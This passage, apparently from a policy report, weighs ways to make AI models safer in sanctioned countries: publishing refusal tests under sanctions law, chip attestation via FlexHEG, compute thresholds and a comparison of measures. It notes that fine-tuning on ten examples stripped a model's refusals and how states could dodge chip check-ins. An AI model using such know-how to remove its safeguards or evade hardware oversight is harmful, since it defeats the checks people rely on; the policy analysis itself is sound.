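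These measures would mostly reduce accidents, and some misuse by customers of domestic clouds. They would not restrain a state hacker, who can leave the filter out. They also depend on the operator's willingness to act, since a free test set doesn't give a company a reason to publish a bad result. A bank or ministry could run the same tests before buying, so it may be better to aim the tests at customers.

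#### What sanctions law allows

American law mostly allows the sharing of finished publications but restricts help given to particular recipients. The export regulations do not apply to most published material, and the Iran sanctions exempt information and informational materials. OFAC says, for example, that a company may send copy-ready advertisements to Iran under this exemption, but that the general licence does not let it use Iranian marketing services. By the same reasoning, an American university could probably post a Persian test set for anyone to use. If it wrote a custom test for a laboratory in Tehran or trained the laboratory's staff, it would be providing a service and could need a licence.

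The general licence also allows anti-malware software for Iran, and other software that supports online communication. A published filter for a chat service might qualify, but a filter for a hospital's records system is a harder case because the system's purpose is not communication.

Direct contact became harder in August 2026 because two of the licences OFAC suspended had covered academic exchanges and Iranians' participation in conferences. Activities relying on the suspended licences had to stop by 8 September, according to the University of California's notice to staff, *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026). An American institute that wants to bring an Iranian tester to a workshop may now need an individual licence, which OFAC will refuse by default. A warning that a model might give patients the wrong dose could fall under the exception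 for danger to life, but publishing it would be quicker than applying for a licence.

Publication helps only if people can reach the website. Jafarbeklou reports that foreign servers block Iranian users from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and that students get round such blocks with unverified tools that may expose their data. Publishers could let anyone copy the tests to other sites, including Chinese and Iranian ones, and sign the files so that users can tell if someone has altered them. None of these rules would stop a Swiss or Brazilian university from working with Cubans directly, although its bank and its American partners might object.

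#### Whether tests reveal dangerous knowledge

Some tests would help an attacker if they were published. A biology test that includes correct answers about a pathogen contains the knowledge it tests for, and a simulated network that comes with a full solution teaches hacking. Just Security has also raised the possibility that export controls apply to a model's output, separately from its weights. A researcher who publishes a model's answers along with the questions could therefore release controlled technical data by accident.

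Refusal tests mostly avoid this problem because they need only the requests, and a sentence asking how to make a nerve agent doesn't reveal how to make one. An attacker could use the published requests to check that a modified model no longer refuses, or write answers to them and use those as training data. But ten examples were enough to undo the safeguards in the 2023 experiment, and anyone can write ten harmful requests, so publishing several hundred more gives an attacker very little.

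Researchers could publish the refusal and accident tests, and keep the realistic hacking exercises and the answers to dangerous questions private. But excluded countries would still be unable to measure a model's most dangerous abilities, so they would have to rely on British and American results for the original model.

Too much secrecy also does harm. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules intended to stop the spread of biological weapons may be making their spread more likely. Export law could similarly make AI less safe if fear of breaking it stopped researchers from warning each other that a widely used model had started answering questions it should refuse.

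### Checks built into chips

Gomes proposes putting the checks in the hardware, building on FlexHEG, a design for AI chips with a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor that monitors the chip. The second processor could issue an attestation, a digitally signed statement that others can verify. For example, an attestation could confirm that a training run used fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the data or the model.

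Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

- Every training run above a set size must produce a signed record of the computation and the chips used.
- The most capable models must run only as registered copies, so that nobody can secretly duplicate them.
- Chips must check in at intervals with a licensing authority, and those that fail to do so lose some of their capability but do not shut down.

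Sellers could offer excluded countries legal chips that carry these checks, so that a Cuban health service, for example, would not have to buy smuggled chips without them. Gomes recommends subsidised trials in public services such as health and education, though trials in Cuba or Iran would also require a change in sanctions. Chips can renew their licences offline, which would help in countries with frequent internet shutdowns.

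The first rule would miss the changes that most affect safety training. A standard estimate of the computation in a training run is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A compute threshold low enough to catch the removal of a model's refusals would also catch almost every use of a chip for training. Suppose someone removes the refusals from a model with 7 billion parameters by training it on ten examples of 200 tokens each, five times over. Training on those 10,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10^14 operations, which one Nvidia H100 can do in roughly a second. Gomes notes that the European Commission treats 10^23 operations as a sign that a developer has trained a general-purpose model. That is more than 200 million times as many operations. Even T-Bank's main training run for T-Pro, with 32 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, falls below the Commission's threshold, at about 8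 × 10^21 operations.

Gomes relies on other measures, such as new safety tests and legal liability, to deal with such modifications. Chip attestation is better suited to large training runs, such as one a state uses to build a new model in secret. It could also limit large unregistered deployments, but not a small private copy on an older machine.

The main gap is chips already in use, which will keep running for years without full FlexHEG protection because it would have to be built into new chips. Gomes compares this to the phase-out of leaded petrol, where governments tolerated old stock while new production met the stricter standard. The comparison understates the risk of hacking, because a group needs only about ten old chips to run a model like Kimi K3.

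If the design worked, smuggling would become less useful over time, because a chip smuggled after the change would still carry the second processor and lose performance when it missed a check-in. Buyers in Iran and North Korea would then prefer older chips, or chips from a manufacturer outside the scheme. Attestation would also require everyone to trust that the enclosure could withstand a state's engineers, who could take as long as they liked to open it. Ordinary processors already offer secure processing, but graphics chips were on average about 12 times as fast in tests with DeepSeek models that Gomes cites, so the existing technology suits only small models.

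OFAC's limit on computers for Iran shows that a hardware rule can use the wrong measure of performance. Since June 2024, the general licence has covered laptops only up to one "weighted teraflop". This unit is based on the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations, while language models mostly use much less precise numbers. A gaming laptop can be slow at high-precision arithmetic but fast at low-precision arithmetic, so it could fall under the limit and still run a useful model.

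Nvidia, which designs most of the leading chips, TSMC, which makes them, and the American government would all have to adopt the scheme. China would have to include its own chipmakers, or excluded countries could eventually buy from them. Gomes argues that manufacturers would accept one international standard to avoid many national ones, and that a group of states could share control over the rules. Without shared control, Iran and Russia would see the check-in, with some justification, as an American off switch.

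An international agency would oversee the system, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities. Gomes suggests that regional bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur set up their own authorities to verify compliance. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and North Korea belong to none of these three. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging for the hardest case, North Korea, which expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and later built nuclear weapons.

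### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Misuse by states | Misuse by others | Accidents | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored chatbot for civilians | Little change | Some reduction | Probably the largest reduction | OFAC, the company, perhaps the Commerce Department; the local government can block it |
| American limits on hosting Chinese weights | Almost none | Slight reduction | Could increase them, by making fixes and tests harder to get | The American government |
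| Joint American and Chinese licensing of the strongest new models | Some delay, unless Beijing transfers models privately | A longer delay | Little change | Both governments |
| Published tests, filters and warnings | None | Some reduction on domestic clouds | Clear reduction where operators use them | The publishers and local operators |
| Chip attestation | Some reduction in secret large-scale training, years from now | Little change | Little change | Chipmakers, the United States and China |

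Publishing tests and warnings is the cheapest of these measures and could begin without a change in American law. Its benefits are modest, but it does not require anyone to trust the Iranian or Russian government. Monitored access could do more for civilians in Iran and Cuba, but it has almost no political support in Washington. Joint licensing is the only measure here with a realistic chance of slowing state hackers within a few years. It would require the Chinese government to restrict an industry it has spent years promoting.

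Some of the measures would also interfere with each other. Hugging Face distributes test sets and safety filters as well as models. If new liability rules led it to remove everything connected with Qwen or Kimi, a hospital in Havana that had already downloaded one of those models could still have its old copy but lose the easiest place to find a warning about it.
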